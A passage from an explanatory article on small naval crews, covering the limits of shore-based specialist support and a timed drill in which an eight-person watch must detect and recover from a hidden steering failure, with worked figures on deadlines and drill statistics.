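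Small crews also do not always bring the expected savings. The article describes how the US Navy paid for new technology with the savings it expected from cutting posts. Some of the technology did not work well enough, and some needed a different kind of operator or maintainer, so the Navy saved no labour.

Specialists ashore can watch machinery data from several ships and guide a sailor through an unfamiliar repair, so each ship needs fewer experts. But the link to shore may fail at the same time as the equipment. If specialists with a working link could solve half of the faults that defeat the crew, and the link worked 95% of the time, they would solve about 48% of those faults. If the link survived only one in five of the attacks or blackouts that cause the worst faults, they would solve only 10% of the worst faults.

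Shore support can justify a smaller crew for maintenance and planning, but not for the first hour after a serious failure. Crews should hold some drills with the shore link switched off.

### A steering drill for eight people

A drill for a ship with eight people on watch could test several of these remedies at once. The officer of the watch, a helmsman and a navigator who also works the radio are on the bridge. Two people follow contacts in the combat information centre. One engineer sits at the machinery console, another walks the machinery spaces, and one sailor has no fixed post.

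The exercise begins with the ship in open water and no traffic nearby. A trainer disconnects the normal follow-up steering from the rudder and makes the rudder indicator show whatever angle the helmsman orders, so the display looks normal while the rudder stays in the middle. The trainer also sets off a flood alarm in the generator room, because people monitor automation worst when other work competes for their attention. The engineer walking the machinery spaces goes to investigate. Timing starts when the officer of the watch orders a turn to starboard.

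The time allowed comes from an imagined rock one nautical mile (1,852 metres) ahead. If the ship travels at 12 knots, or 6.2 metres per second, and needs 600 metres to turn clear, the crew has

(1,852 − 600) / 6.2 ≈ 200 seconds.

Three minutes leaves a small margin.

| Deadline | Expected sign | What the watch has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | The indicator shows 10 degrees to starboard, but the compass heading does not change | Say aloud that the order and the ship's response disagree |
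| 2 minutes | The labels show that the bridge has control and the autopilot is off | Read out both labels, and simulate a radio warning to nearby ships |
| 3 minutes | The ship turns when the helmsman uses the non-follow-up switch, though the indicator is still wrong | Start the turn and steer by compass |
| 10 minutes | The trainer declares the switch and the main telephone dead | Steer from the steering gear room by sound-powered telephone, reading the pointer on the rudder itself |

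The test includes a radio warning because McCain's crew failed to tell nearby ships that they thought they had lost steering. To pass, the watch has to meet all four deadlines without a hint, keep a lookout throughout and have someone deal with the flood alarm. The engineer at the console can't leave, so the sailor without a fixed post has to go to the steering gear room. That sailor may not be an engineer but still needs to know how to move the rudder.

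The drill also needs a trainer and a safety observer beside the rudder, who must come from the 16 crew members off watch unless the navy sends them from shore. A simulator avoids this for the first three stages but can't test whether the ship's own telephone works.

Drills are much better at finding a crew's weaknesses than at certifying that it has none, because a few passes prove little. A watch that would succeed only 70% of the time has about a one in three chance of passing three drills in a row. To be 95% confident that a watch would succeed at least 90% of the time, a navy would need to see it pass 29 drills in a row. At one drill a fortnight, that takes more than a year, by which time many of the crew will have moved on. The fault also has to change each time, or the watch will learn the answer instead of the method.

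The remedy for a failure depends on which deadline the watch missed. If nobody noticed that the ship was not turning, the bridge needs an alarm that compares the rudder order with the change of heading. If the watch noticed but could not find the cause, it needs clearer labels or a better emergency card. If the sailor reached the steering gear but did not know what to do, the remedy is training. If nobody was free to go, training will not help, and the ship needs a ninth person on watch.

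Until the watch passes a repeat test, the captain can set limits based on the time it actually took. If the watch took five minutes to start the turn instead of three, the ship would travel a mile at 12 knots before turning, so it should stay at least 1.3 miles from anything it could hit. To pass one mile from a danger, it should slow to about 8 knots.
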